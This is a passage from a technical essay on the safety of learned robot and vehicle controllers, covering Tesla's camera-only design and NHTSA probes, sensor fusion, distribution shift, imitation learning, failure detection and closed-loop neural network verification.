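$$\sigma^2 = w^2\sigma_c^2 + (1-w)^2\sigma_r^2$$

where σ_c and σ_r are the errors of the camera and the radar. The best weight for the camera is 0.9 in clear air. Suppose that fog then raises the camera's error to 2 m and leaves the radar's unchanged.

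| How the car combines them | Error in clear air | Error in fog |
|---|---|---|
| Camera alone | 0.20 m | 2.0 m |
| Equal weights | 0.32 m | 1.0 m |
| Best weights for clear air | 0.19 m | 1.8 m |
| Best weights for the actual conditions | 0.19 m | 0.6 m |

In clear air, Musk's claim holds up fairly well. The radar reduces the error by at most 5%, and poorly chosen weights make the combined estimate worse than the camera's alone. In fog, the radar is very valuable, but only if the software detects that the camera has degraded and stops relying on it. Musk's argument is therefore strongest for a car that can't assess the reliability of its own sensors. Such a car is also at risk with cameras alone, because it can't determine when to slow down.

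Tesla also argues that data and training matter more than hardware. Millions of customers' cars supply camera recordings, while each added type of sensor would need its own training data, as Cummings noted. Removing a sensor also frees engineers to improve the rest. Teslarati's *Tesla plans big safety improvements for Full Self-Driving v15* (2026) describes software as the company's main route to greater safety and reports that version 15 has a much larger neural network. Musk adds that people drive with eyes and brains, so cameras and artificial neural networks should be enough. But people also crash in fog, and cameras that match human eyesight would have the same weakness.

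Musk may accept some of this. According to 快科技's *NHTSA施压特斯拉交出“雷达拯救我们”文件* (2026), a Chinese summary of Electrek's reporting, he once conceded in a private message that high-resolution radar combined with cameras would beat cameras alone, but said no satisfactory radar was available at the time.

Sterling Anderson, who used to run Tesla's Autopilot programme, rejects the camera-only approach. In an October 2026 interview with The Verge, reported in Playtech's *Fostul șef Tesla Autopilot critică dur strategia lui Elon Musk*, he called it almost dogmatic and said it ignored physics. Radar measures relative speed directly, while software has to infer speed from a series of camera images. Anderson is now product chief at General Motors, which is developing a competing system with cameras, radar and lidar, so he isn't a neutral judge.

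### Did removing radar reduce false braking?

Complaints about unnecessary braking offer a partial test. By May 2022, a year after Tesla began to drop radar, NHTSA (2022) had received 758 reports of unexpected braking in Model 3 and Model Y cars from the 2021 and 2022 model years. Many of those cars had no radar, so removing it had not solved the problem.

Reports of unexpected braking later became rare. Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026) gives 45 reports for 2024, 19 for 2025 and three for the first half of 2026. Tesla had released software updates aimed at the problem in early 2022. NHTSA closed the inquiry, which by then covered 695,000 cars, on 2 July 2026. It judged that the braking didn't make the cars leave their lanes or bring the vehicle behind close enough to cause a collision.

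This is good evidence for Tesla's claim that software can reduce false alarms without another sensor. It isn't conclusive, because owners may have grown used to the problem and stopped reporting it. Needless stops can also cause fatal crashes. TechRadar's *Tesla telemetry reportedly reveals that Autopilot was active during two fatal crashes* describes two crashes in October 2025 in which other vehicles struck Teslas that had stopped on freeways with driver assistance active. Nobody has established why the cars stopped. The systems may have braked for a false alarm, or they may have stopped the cars because the drivers had fallen asleep or become ill.

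Reducing false alarms can also increase misses. In a separate investigation of Tesla's driving in poor visibility, NHTSA has asked the company for every change since April 2023 that reduced false braking in such conditions, and for the effect on misses.

### Tesla's cars in glare, fog and dust

That separate investigation is the most direct public test of the camera-only design. On 18 March 2026, NHTSA upgraded it to an engineering analysis (EA26002) covering an estimated 3,203,754 Teslas equipped with Full Self-Driving. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) reports nine crashes in conditions such as glare and airborne dust, one of them fatal. The agency is also examining six more recent incidents that may be related.

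Tesla has no second type of sensor to fall back on when its cameras can't see, so it built a system to detect when their view is degraded and warn the driver. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, this system did not detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or gave no warning until just before impact. The agency found more crashes of this kind in Tesla's responses, and in each one the software had lost track of a vehicle ahead or had never detected it.

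Tesla began to develop an update the day after it reported the fatal crash to the regulator. Tesla's analysis was that the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it. The true number of crashes may be higher, because Tesla said gaps in its data kept it from consistently finding them all. In its document closing the first stage of the inquiry, NHTSA notes Tesla's claim that a new way of processing camera data, "direct photon-counting", eliminates the effect of glare. The agency didn't know when Tesla had released its update or which cars had it.

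NHTSA doesn't say how far the 3.2 million cars drove in poor visibility, or how often similar cars with radar crashed in the same conditions. Without those figures, we can't turn the nine crashes into a rate or judge whether that rate is low. The crashes do show how the design fails, and they fit the calculation above, in which a car does badly when it keeps trusting a degraded sensor.

The driver, who is supposed to be the independent backup, sees by the same light as the cameras, so fog and glare can impair both together. Radar doesn't have that problem. A driver who has been relying on the car may also need time to notice the danger, so a late warning is especially harmful.

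In *Information Request ID EA26002-01*, a letter dated 2 July 2026, NHTSA asks Tesla why in 2024 it changed the colour of its "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed the chime. It also asks how far away the system can detect objects in clear air, fog, smoke and glare. The request that attracted most attention concerns an internal document titled "Radar Saves Us", which Tesla had already handed over. NHTSA calls the document "particularly relevant" to Tesla's understanding of what a camera-only system can't do, and now wants the emails, test records and technical reports behind it.

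The title is suggestive, but it isn't a finding, and the document's contents aren't public. Tesla asked for more time to answer eight of the 24 requests, including this one, and NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) moved the deadline to 23 September. The agency has announced no conclusion since then. Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars*, written after a crash on 13 October, treats the investigation as open. Even a recall might not settle the argument about radar, because the alleged defect is a failure to detect poor visibility and warn the driver, which Tesla could try to fix with software.

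### What fused perception loses with a sensor

Researchers can test the question more cleanly by switching sensors off. Wang, Caesar and colleagues (2024) did so in *UniBEV*, using recordings of real driving and a detector built to work even when a sensor is missing. They scored the detector by mean average precision, which runs from 0 to 100 and falls with both missed objects and false alarms.

| Sensors available to UniBEV | Mean average precision |
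|---|---|
| Cameras and lidar | 64.2 |
| Lidar only | 58.2 |
| Cameras only | 35.0 |

The detector's score fell by 6 points without the cameras and by 29 without the lidar, so it relied much more on the lidar. Counting the two sensors as two full channels would overestimate the car's protection. Software design also mattered. Averaged over the three rows, UniBEV scored 52.5, while BEVFusion, a well-known earlier system, scored 43.5. These figures don't show that cameras are inadequate for driving, since Tesla trains on far more data than the researchers had, and the score depends on the precision of three-dimensional positions, which lidar measures directly.

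Adding radar helps most in bad weather, as expected from its physics. *L4DR* (Huang and colleagues, 2025) combined lidar with a radar that also measures height, which improved mean average precision in simulated fog by up to 20% over lidar alone. *Availability-Aware Sensor Fusion via Unified Canonical Space* (Paek and Kong, 2025) combined cameras, lidar and radar so that the software can rely less on a degraded sensor. On K-Radar, a set of recordings that includes rain, fog and snow, the system scored 73.6% for detecting objects in three dimensions, a reported 20.1% improvement on earlier methods. These results are some evidence that a trained network can resolve many conflicts between sensors.

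A harder test is to degrade several sensors together. *MSC-Bench* (2025), by Hao and colleagues, applies 16 types of corruption to cameras and lidar, both separately and together. It tests ten models that combine the two sensors, six for detecting objects and four for mapping the road. The models performed much worse in bad weather and after sensor failures. Much of the software in this field is designed for every sensor to be present and working, so it can perform badly even when one good sensor remains.

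The low odds of sensors failing together by chance give no protection against deliberate interference. *Invisible for Both Camera and LiDAR* (Cao et al., 2021) showed that a single physical object could escape detection by both types of sensor. *Fusion Is Not Enough* (Cheng et al., 2024) showed that interfering with the cameras alone could defeat software that also had good lidar data. Extra sensors generally make an attack harder, but an attacker looks for a weakness they share, and the network that combines their data is often part of that weakness.

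None of these benchmarks measures β for a car on the road. A developer could estimate it by running a separate detector on each sensor and counting how often one misses an object that the other has also missed. If each channel misses 0.01% of the time, collecting 300 misses by one channel would take about 3 million decisions. If the other channel shared none of those misses, that would show with 95% confidence that β is below 1%. But to justify the original calculation, β would have to be as low as the miss rate itself, 0.01%. Showing that would take 30,000 unshared misses and 300 million decisions, as many as testing the two channels together from the start. The developer would also need a third way of knowing that an object was there, because neither channel records an object that both miss.

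## Can a learned system cope with conditions it was not trained on?

Fog and glare degrade a robot's sensor data, but a learned controller can fail even with perfect sensor data if the situation differs from those it was trained on. More training data helps a lot with some of these differences and very little with others.

### Three kinds of distribution shift

Let x be what the robot's sensors record and a the correct action. The training examples follow a distribution P, which combines how often each scene occurs with which action is right in it:

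$$P(x,a) = P(x)\,P(a \mid x)$$

Distribution shift means that the robot meets a different distribution, Q(x, a), in use.

New conditions may bring covariate shift, in which the scenes differ from those in training but the right action for each scene stays the same. If P is the distribution of scenes x and right actions a in training, and Q is the distribution in use, then Q(x) differs from P(x) but Q(a | x) equals P(a | x). *A comparative study of conformal prediction methods for valid uncertainty quantification* (2024) gives this definition. For example, a car trained in California should still brake for a cyclist in snow, even though its cameras have never recorded one.

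The right action may also change while the scene looks the same. In most of the United States, a driver may stop at a red light and then turn right. In New York City this is usually illegal. A car trained elsewhere would recognize the light correctly and still turn, and training it on more pictures of red lights from other cities wouldn't help. The developer has to include the car's city in the network's input and train the network on examples from New York.

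Finally, the robot's own errors can put it in situations it was not trained on. A car that learned by copying people has mostly seen the road from the middle of the lane, because that is where people drive. If it drifts half a metre towards the kerb, even on a familiar road in good weather, it has few examples of how to get back.

### How small errors compound

A standard result in imitation learning limits how much harm this drift can do. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, restate a bound that Ross and Bagnell had proved earlier. Suppose that a controller π copies an expert π*, and that in the situations the expert gets into, it picks the wrong action with probability ε. Each step costs between 0 and 1. Over T steps, the total expected cost J satisfies

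$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + T^2\varepsilon$$

With an error rate of 0.001 over 100 steps, compounding errors can push the extra cost towards 100² × 0.001 = 10. Without compounding, it would be 100 × 0.001 = 0.1.

The bound grows with the square of the number of steps because one mistake can lead to errors at every later step. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) gives the informal argument. The chance that the first error happens at step t is ε(1 − ε)^(t−1). If the controller never recovers, it also makes an error at every remaining step. Over 100 steps, this gives about 4.9 expected errors, 49 times the number without compounding. For a car that makes ten decisions a second, 100 steps is only 10 seconds. Doubling the drive to 20 seconds doubles the expected number of isolated errors but quadruples the bound.

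Most mistakes are not that bad, because a car that drifts slightly can usually steer back if its controller has learned how. Ross and colleagues proposed a way to teach this, called DAgger. The developer trains a controller on the expert's examples, lets it drive, and records the situations it gets into. The expert then labels each of these with the correct action, and the developer retrains the controller on everything collected so far. After enough rounds, one of the resulting controllers satisfies

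$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + uT\varepsilon + \text{a constant}$$

Here ε is the error rate in situations the controllers themselves reach, and u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total penalty if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If u is 5, the growing part of the bound in the example falls from 10 to 0.5. But u is small only where recovery is possible. Near the edge of a cliff, it could be as large as T, and DAgger's guarantee would then be no better than that of plain copying.

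DAgger also needs an expert to identify the correct action in situations caused by a partly trained controller, and creating those situations on a public road is dangerous. Simulation avoids that danger. Reinforcement learning in simulation has a similar benefit to DAgger, because the car practises in situations that its own mistakes have produced.

For steering, the worst case is worse than the quadratic bound suggests. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* treats an action as either right or wrong, but a steering angle can be slightly wrong. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) constructs problems in which a small error grows exponentially, by a factor of at least 17/16 per step until it reaches a ceiling. Over 100 steps, that multiplies the error by about 380. The result covers smooth controllers on problems designed to be hard, so it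 shows that such growth is possible despite low training error, but not how a typical car behaves.

### When more information makes driving worse

A system that imitates an expert can also learn the wrong reason for the expert's actions. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) illustrates this with two networks that learn to drive from a camera inside the car. One receives the whole image, including a dashboard light that comes on whenever the driver brakes, and the other receives the same image with the dashboard hidden. The light predicts braking almost perfectly in the recordings, so the first network learns to brake when the light is on. When this network drives, the light comes on only after the car brakes, so the network has no cue to start braking. The second network can't see the light, so it has to learn from what is on the road, such as a pedestrian.

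The dashboard is a thought experiment, but de Haan and colleagues tested the same idea on two simulated control tasks and three Atari games. They trained identical networks on the same demonstrations, but gave some of them the expert's previous action as an extra input. In the games, this appeared as a small number in the corner of the screen. Experts often repeat their last action, so the number was a good predictor of the next one. The networks that had it either needed many more demonstrations to play as well as the others or never played as well. In Pong, they predicted the expert's moves better than the other networks did on recordings they hadn't trained on, but scored worse when they played.

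Dequan Wang and others compared driving networks in the video game Grand Theft Auto V. A network that received the car's recent path predicted recorded driving better than one that didn't. But when the two networks drove, the one that received the path averaged 6.5 collisions and 2.9 interventions, while the other averaged 3.4 collisions and 1.3 interventions. The results varied a lot from run to run, so the sizes of these gaps are uncertain.

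The theorem that free information never makes decisions worse doesn't apply to a robot that only copies demonstrated behaviour. A new sensor can add another misleading cue along with useful data, and a test on recorded driving may not reveal the problem.

De Haan and colleagues proposed a two-step remedy. They first trained one network to act with any subset of its inputs hidden, then ran it with different subsets and kept the one that earned the highest reward. In Pong, they compressed each image into 30 numbers, which gives about a billion possible subsets. That was too many to test, so they estimated from a sample how much each input helped or hurt. Performance recovered within tens of attempts on the two control tasks, and in Pong the method matched a network that had never received the misleading number. Choosing the subset by asking an expert instead of using rewards worked on the control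 tasks but not in the games.

The method needs inputs that separate causes from factors that merely accompany them, and its creators had tested it only in simple simulations. Trying out driving policies to see which ones crash is also unsafe with real cars. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) avoids trials by targeting one cue, the previous action, during training on recordings. Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning*, instead vary the starting situation of each demonstration, which breaks some misleading correlations without further questions to the expert. They tested this on two small control tasks, balancing a pole on a cart and reaching with a simulated arm.

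### Can a robot tell that a scene is unfamiliar?

If a car can't handle every condition, it might at least detect the ones it can't handle and slow down. A novelty detector scores each input, with higher scores for inputs less like the training data, and raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold. It can miss an unfamiliar input or raise a false alarm on a familiar one, and the threshold sets the balance between the two.

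Unfamiliar inputs are rare, and this makes false alarms a bigger problem than the error rates suggest. Suppose that 1 camera frame in 10,000 is unfamiliar, and that the detector catches 95% of those and raises a false alarm on 5% of the rest. The share of alarms that are real is

$$\frac{0.0001 \times 0.95}{0.0001 \times 0.95 + 0.9999 \times 0.05} \approx 0.0019$$

or about 0.2%. At ten frames a second, the car would get a false alarm every two seconds and a real one about every 18 minutes. For half the alarms to be real, the false alarm rate would have to fall from 5% to about 0.01%.

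The car could still respond to such weak alarms if the response caused little disruption. With the earlier penalties of 1 for a needless stop and 1,000 for a collision, stopping at every alarm would make sense only if more than about half of all unfamiliar frames would otherwise end in a collision. Slowing down slightly is much less disruptive than stopping, but a car that did so every two seconds would never get up to speed.

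Waiting for several alarms in a row works better, because an unfamiliar scene usually lasts for many frames. If the detector has to flag three consecutive frames and its errors are independent, it still catches 86% of unfamiliar scenes, and about 41% of its alarms are real. But its errors will cluster, as missed detections do, and an odd but harmless building will probably trigger false alarms for as long as it is in view.

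Even a perfect novelty detector would solve only part of the problem, because it examines x alone and can't detect that the right action for a familiar scene has changed, as at the red light in New York. It may also flag a new type of lorry that poses no difficulty, yet miss a familiar-looking pedestrian who does something the planner handles badly.

Researchers disagree about how far novelty detection can be learned. Learning it is difficult because the training data contains no examples of what the detector is supposed to find. For example, two cities could look identical on ordinary days but differ in their unusual scenes. In one, these would be floods, which look nothing like the training data. In the other, they would be workers directing traffic in everyday clothes, who look almost like ordinary pedestrians. The training data would be the same in both cities, so a developer couldn't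 use it to determine which detector to build.

*On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, 2024) defines a problem as learnable if some method can get arbitrarily close to the best possible performance, given enough data. The paper proves that novelty detection is not learnable in several settings, but notes that some of the conditions behind these proofs may not hold in practice, and works out when detection is learnable. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) describes the earlier theory as "highly pessimistic". It shows that several of the negative results become positive if the amount of data needed may depend on the particular problem, instead of being the same for every problem in the class. This weaker requirement matters for a safety case, because a developer who doesn't know which problem a vehicle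 will face on the road can't say in advance how much data is enough.

### A guarantee that lapses when conditions change

Conformal prediction is a popular way to choose the threshold because it comes with a mathematical guarantee. A developer who wants at most 5% false alarms could record 99 successful runs, note the highest score in each, and set the threshold at the 95th lowest. If the next successful run comes from the same conditions, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. Only the top five places are above the threshold, so the chance of a false alarm is at most 5%. This guarantee holds for any scoring method, even a bad one.

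The guarantee relies on exchangeability, meaning that the new run could swap places with any of the 99 without changing the odds. If the 99 runs took place in dry weather and the next one is in snow, the guarantee no longer holds, even though the detector is meant for such changes in conditions. If half of all successful runs in snow exceeded the threshold, for example, the false alarm rate would be 50%. Even in familiar conditions, the guarantee covers only false alarms. *SAFE* (2025), a failure detector for robots that uses this method, limits how often a successful run triggers an alarm, but not how many failures go undetected.

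Statisticians have extended the guarantee to some kinds of shift. *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (2019) weights each recorded run by how much more common its conditions are in use than in the recordings. If snow made up 5% of the recordings and makes up half of the driving, each snowy run counts ten times. The developer has to know these ratios or estimate them from plenty of data collected in the new conditions. If the recordings contain no snow, weighting can't make up for it. In *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022) handle gradual drift by giving recent data more weight. The guarantee then weakens in proportion to the drift instead of vanishing.

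When the change in conditions is large, sudden and unknown, the guarantees are weaker. *Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) describes methods that keep adjusting as data arrives, but they guarantee the error rate only on average over time. If fog comes on 5% of days, a method with an average error rate of 5% could be wrong on every foggy day and right on all the others.

### Robot arms when the light, camera or layout changes

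The best public measurements of how distribution shift affects learned systems come from robot arms. Many arms now run on vision-language-action models, which are learned controllers built from networks already trained on images and text. These controllers take camera images and an instruction such as "put the bowl on the plate" and output movements. On the standard test, a set of simulated household tasks called LIBERO, the best controllers succeed more than 95% of the time.

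*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) changed one thing at a time in these tasks. It tested a version of OpenVLA-OFT, a widely used open controller, that was trained on all four groups of tasks. The controller's success rate was 97.6% on the original tasks, 92.7% in different lighting, 55.6% after the main camera moved and 21.7% when the arm started in a different position. Later systems, such as those in *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* (w²VLA, June 2026) and *ΔWAM* (October 2026), have a different pattern of strengths.

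| What changed | OpenVLA-OFT | OpenVLA-OFT with more varied training | w²VLA | ΔWAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 97.6% | not given | 88.6% | 98.2% |
| Lighting | 92.7% | 94.9% | 87.0% | 86.8% |
| Wording of the instruction | 81.0% | 85.8% | 88.6% | 91.2% |
| Layout of objects | 68.7% | 77.6% | 67.3% | 58.4% |
| Starting position of the arm | 21.7% | 30.3% | not given | 96.2% |
| Camera position | 55.6% | 92.8% | 9.8% | 60.9% |

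A change that defeats one system may barely affect another. In 2025, sensitivity to the arm's starting position looked like a basic weakness. A year later ΔWAM had almost eliminated it, although the system still does badly when objects move. Scores on unchanged tasks are a very poor guide to these differences. ΔWAM and OpenVLA-OFT score nearly the same on those tasks but differ by 75 points when the arm starts in a different position.

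Some of the apparent robustness is also misleading, because rewording instructions makes no difference to a controller that ignores them. When Fei and colleagues gave OpenVLA-OFT a blank instruction, its success on one group of tasks hardly changed. When they told controllers to pick up the tomato sauce instead of the alphabet soup, success fell almost to zero, and the arm often carried out the original task. Moving the target object reduced success much more than adding clutter did, which suggests that the controllers had partly memorized where things were. *What Does It Take For A Generalist Robot Policy To Adapt* (2026) reports an extreme case in which two controllers that did well on familiar scenes failed every time on all five tasks after two objects swapped places.

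Controllers evaluated on LIBERO are trained and tested in nearly the same simulated rooms. *RoboLab* (Yang, Dagli and colleagues, 2026), a project led by NVIDIA, tested controllers trained on real robots on 120 new tasks in a realistic simulator. The best, Physical Intelligence's π0.5, had a success rate of 28.0%. This fell to 15.3% with vaguer instructions, so the controller evidently does use the wording. On two simple tasks, π0.5 succeeded at least 90% of the time in every kind of lighting, 85% after the outside camera was moved, and 60% after the wrist camera was moved.

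The wrist camera is an extra sensor that helps the robot but also makes it dependent on that camera. Fei and colleagues found that much of the resistance to lighting changes comes from the wrist camera, because its close-up view stays fairly stable. With the other camera blacked out, three controllers still succeeded on 43% to 67% of tasks. But this dependence also means that a knock to the wrist camera matters more than a knock to the other one.

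Real conditions also change while a robot is working. In *LIBERO-MAX*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) ran 14 controllers through 8,000 pairs of simulated tasks. The two runs in each pair were identical until the arm came close to an object, when something changed in one of them, such as the target's position or the camera angle. The change lowered success by 11 to 26 percentage points, depending on the controller. Even the best controller failed about a fifth of the tasks it would otherwise have completed. Overall, moving the target or its destination and altering what the cameras recorded lowered success the most. One cause is that many controllers plan several movements at once and may carry out the old plan before taking a new image. Taking images more often isn't a full solution, because the changes still lowered success at every interval tested.

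Tests on physical robots give broadly similar results but involve far fewer trials. *WLA³* (2026) averaged 81.9% on six tasks with new object positions, lighting and backgrounds, nearly 16 percentage points above π0.5. *Mask World Model* (2026) scored 56.3% in changed lighting and 42.5% with objects in new colours. *Juno* (2026) succeeded in 15 of 20 attempts against a new background and 14 of 20 when the working height and the objects changed as well. With 15 successes in 20 attempts, the true rate could plausibly be from about 53% to 89%, so small differences between such systems are weak evidence that one is better than another.

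All of these tests count completed tasks and do not record injuries. A robot that harmlessly drops a towel fails, while one that knocks over a kettle before putting the bowl on the plate may pass. The scores still show that a small change in surroundings can sharply change a controller's behaviour, which matters for a robot working next to people.

### How early failure detectors warn

Developers have begun to add detectors that look for signs of a coming failure instead of an unfamiliar scene, which avoids alarms about things that are odd but harmless. *SAFE* monitors the controller's internal activity and raises an alarm when a failure score passes a threshold that rises and falls over the course of a normal run. *VLA-FAIL* (2026) combines two signals. One reliably detects many failures, including dangerous movements, but only once the robot is behaving erratically. The other doesn't depend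 on erratic movement and can warn sooner. Either signal can trigger an alarm, which catches more failures but also causes more false alarms.

Earlier alarms are usually less certain. A detector with a strict limit on false alarms has to wait for more evidence. *FailureSpot* (2026) measures this tradeoff on unfamiliar tasks by comparing when the alarm is raised with when the failure began, at different false alarm limits. For an arm folding towels, an alarm just after the failure begins may be good enough. A car at 40 mph needs about 2.6 s of firm braking to stop, so an alarm that comes when its controller goes wrong may be too late.

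These detectors are also learned, so they suffer from distribution shift too. *SAFECAST* (2026) tries to limit this by changing the data used to train the detector and set its threshold. Identifying the type of failure is harder. *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (2026) tested whether a detector on a real robot could identify the type of failure from five possibilities. One version was right 54.3% of the time on tasks it had trained on and 21.7% on new ones, compared with 20% for guessing. On a new task, the alarm could therefore trigger a stop but not indicate what the robot should do instead, and stopping isn't always safe, for example when the robot is holding a pan of hot oil.

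### Does more varied training close the gap?

Optimists argue that enough data will make unfamiliar conditions familiar, and Fei and colleagues provide some direct support. After they retrained OpenVLA-OFT on more than 20,000 successful runs with varied scenes, its success rate when the camera was moved rose from 55.6% to 92.8%, although it was still only 30.3% when the arm's starting position changed. But the training runs varied the same things as the test, so the result shows that training can cover changes developers have thought of, not that a system can cope with changes they haven't.

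The strongest recent evidence comes from real homes. In September 2026 the Californian company Figure tested humanoid robots running its new network, Helix 2.5, in 30 homes that were not used in training. The robots completed 237 of 420 attempts (56%) at making beds, folding towels and tidying toys, according to 爱范儿's *机器人首次“空手闯进”30个陌生家庭，进门就干活* (2026). An otherwise similar network without the initial training on Figure's recordings of human behaviour completed 9%. NOWnews' *免特訓直接上工！美打掃機器人親民價比鐘點工便宜 鋪床摺衣都行* reports that the recordings include more than 16 million videos, and that the success rates were 67% for beds, 62% for towels and 40% for toys, with no credit for partly finished tasks.

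This result is impressive, and the test is better than most because nobody chose the rooms to suit the robot's training data. The comparison also isolates the effect of the extra data, because Figure kept the other training conditions the same. However, the results are the company's own, and Gulf News' *Robot walks into 30 stranger homes* notes that they have not been peer reviewed.

Physical Intelligence's *π0.7* (2026) similarly reports a "step-change in generalization", including a robot that folded laundry although the training data contained no laundry folding by that type of robot. But the model's success with an air fryer depended heavily on how people described the job. In BusinessGhana's *Physical Intelligence a hot robotics startup says its new robot brain can*, a researcher named Shi says that about half an hour of rewording the instructions raised the success rate from 5% to 95%.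 The network evidently had the skill already, so its training had generalized further than the first attempts suggested. However, a person instructing the robot in an ordinary home won't know which wording works.

How fast a system improves matters as much as whether it improves. The extra data roughly halved Helix's failure rate, from 91% to 44%. Reaching one failure in 1,000 attempts would take about nine more halvings. This may happen, since Figure says its results improve predictably as the data grows, as they do for language models. But if Koopman is right that rare situations are heavy-tailed, each halving will take more data than the last.

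Companies are moving ahead before this question is answered. 1X, a rival of Figure, is taking orders for a home robot called NEO. Market Business News' *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* reports that NEO's owners will be able to schedule a remote human expert to supervise unfamiliar or complicated tasks.

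## How much of a learned controller can be verified?

A home robot with a remote expert on call, such as 1X's NEO, depends on someone noticing when its learned controller is about to make a mistake. A mathematical proof could rule out some mistakes before anyone switches the robot on. Engineers can now produce such proofs for small networks that receive exact measurements. For networks that use a camera, the proofs cover only tiny images from a model of the world. No published proof covers a network like those that drive robotaxis.

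### What a proof would show

Closed-loop verification treats the controller and the robot as one system. Let s_t be the state at step t, such as a car's speed and its distance from an obstacle. The controller π chooses an action from the state, and a model of the physics, f, gives the next state:

$$s_{t+1} = f(s_t, \pi(s_t))$$

An engineer picks a set I of allowed starting states, a set A of unsafe states (for example, a distance of zero or less) and a number of steps T. The proof has to establish that

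$$s_t \notin A \quad \text{for every } s_0 \in I \text{ and every } t \le T$$

Many proofs also require the robot to reach a goal, because otherwise a car that never moved off would pass.

Simulation can't establish this, since the set *I* usually contains infinitely many states and each run tests only one. In *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, Lin, Pinto and Bansal (2025) compared the two approaches on a simulated rover that steers around obstacles with an uncertain estimate of its position. They simulated 10,000 runs with random errors from each starting state on a grid. Many of the states that looked safe in those runs were unsafe, because some sequence of errors within the same limits led to a collision.

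A verifier works with sets of states. From the starting set, it calculates a simple set, often a box, that contains every state the robot could reach one step later, and usually some it could not. It repeats this for each step. If none of the boxes touches an unsafe state, the robot is safe over those steps. If one does, the robot may be unsafe, or the unsafe state may be one that the box includes but the robot can't reach. Much of the research is about making the boxes smaller.

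### Bounding a network that always outputs zero

A network with one input and two identical units is enough to show why the boxes get too big. Each unit is a ReLU, a very common type, which passes on a positive input unchanged and turns a negative one into 0. The network subtracts one unit's output from the other's:

$$y = \mathrm{ReLU}(x) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x)$$

The output y is the difference between two units that receive the same x, and it is always 0. Suppose a verifier is given only that x is between 0 and 1. The simplest method, interval bound propagation, computes a range for each unit and then combines the ranges. Each unit's output is between 0 and 1, so the method computes a range for y from 0 − 1 = −1 to 1 − 0 = 1. This range is too wide because the method ignores that both units receive the same x. If y were a steering command and anything beyond ±0.2 were unsafe, the verifier couldn't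 certify this network, even though it never steers.

Splitting the input range into pieces tightens the bounds. For x between 0 and 0.5, each unit's output is also between 0 and 0.5, so y is between −0.5 and 0.5. The same bounds on y hold for x between 0.5 and 1. Ten equal pieces reduce the bounds to ±0.1, and 100 pieces reduce them to ±0.01. With one input, that means checking only 100 pieces, but dividing each of five inputs as finely takes 100⁵ pieces, or 10 billion.

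Better bounds need fewer pieces. Instead of a range, the verifier can keep two straight lines in x for each unit, one above its output and one below. For x between 0 and 1, each unit's output is exactly x, and x − x = 0. The trouble comes from the kink in the ReLU at zero. For x between −1 and 1, the line (x + 1)/2 lies above the unit's output and x/2 lies below it, so the most y can be is

$$\frac{x+1}{2} - \frac{x}{2} = \frac{1}{2}$$

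and the least is −1/2. The verifier can now split at the kink. If x is positive, both units output x, and if x is negative, both output 0, so y is exactly 0 in both cases.

In a network with n units, the verifier may have to split at every kink, which creates up to 2ⁿ cases, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰ for 300 units. Good bounds let it discard large groups of cases at once, so it usually has to examine only a tiny fraction of them, but no known method avoids exponential growth on the hardest problems.

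Repeated decisions make loose bounds worse. Suppose a car starts within 1 m of the centre of its lane, and its controller halves the offset at every step. After ten steps, the car is within 1 mm of the centre. A verifier that bounds the offset and the correction separately does not account for the correction always being towards the centre, so it would allow an offset of 1.5 m after one step and 58 m after ten. It can avoid this by treating several steps as a single calculation, but that takes much more computation.

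### From single decisions to whole journeys

The first well-known proofs about a safety-critical network concerned ACAS Xu, a system that advises unmanned aircraft on how to avoid collisions. Its developers had compressed a huge table of advice into 45 networks, each with 300 ReLU units. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) introduced a verifier that could handle networks of this size, about ten times larger than earlier methods could handle. The verifier proved, for example, that most of the networks would never advise "clear of conflict" in certain situations where another aircraft was straight ahead and approaching. Some proofs took more than a day, and a few attempts ran out of time. The paper also proved that checking such networks is NP-complete, so the worst cases are thought to be unavoidably slow.

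Reluplex checked one decision at a time. An aircraft could obey a rule like this at every moment and still collide, because the rule doesn't cover how the aircraft moves in response to the advice.

Two of Reluplex's creators, Clark Barrett and Mykel Kochenderfer, have since worked on the closed loop. *Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) describes a verifier called CLIPPER, which treats all the time steps, including the physics, as one long network and carries straight-line bounds through it. When the bounds are too loose, CLIPPER either splits a unit at its kink or divides the range of a state variable at an intermediate time step, whichever it estimates will help more.

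CLIPPER was tested on 12 tasks from a 2025 competition for verification tools. On four tasks, simulations indicated that the controller breaks the required rule, so there was nothing to prove. CLIPPER proved that the controller follows the rule on six of the other eight.

| Task | State variables | Period covered | CLIPPER's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control behind a braking car | 6 | 5 s | Proved in 0.5 s |
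| Steadying a cart with a rotating weight | 4 | 20 s | Proved in 0.7 s |
| Controlling the orientation of a rigid body | 6 | 3 s | Proved in 3.5 s |
| Driving a simple car to a target | 4 | 10 s | Proved in 79 s |
| Avoiding an obstacle, network trained for robustness | 4 | 6 s | Proved in 106 s |
| Avoiding an obstacle, ordinary network | 4 | 6 s | Proved in 865 s |
| Docking a spacecraft | 4 | 40 s | Undecided |
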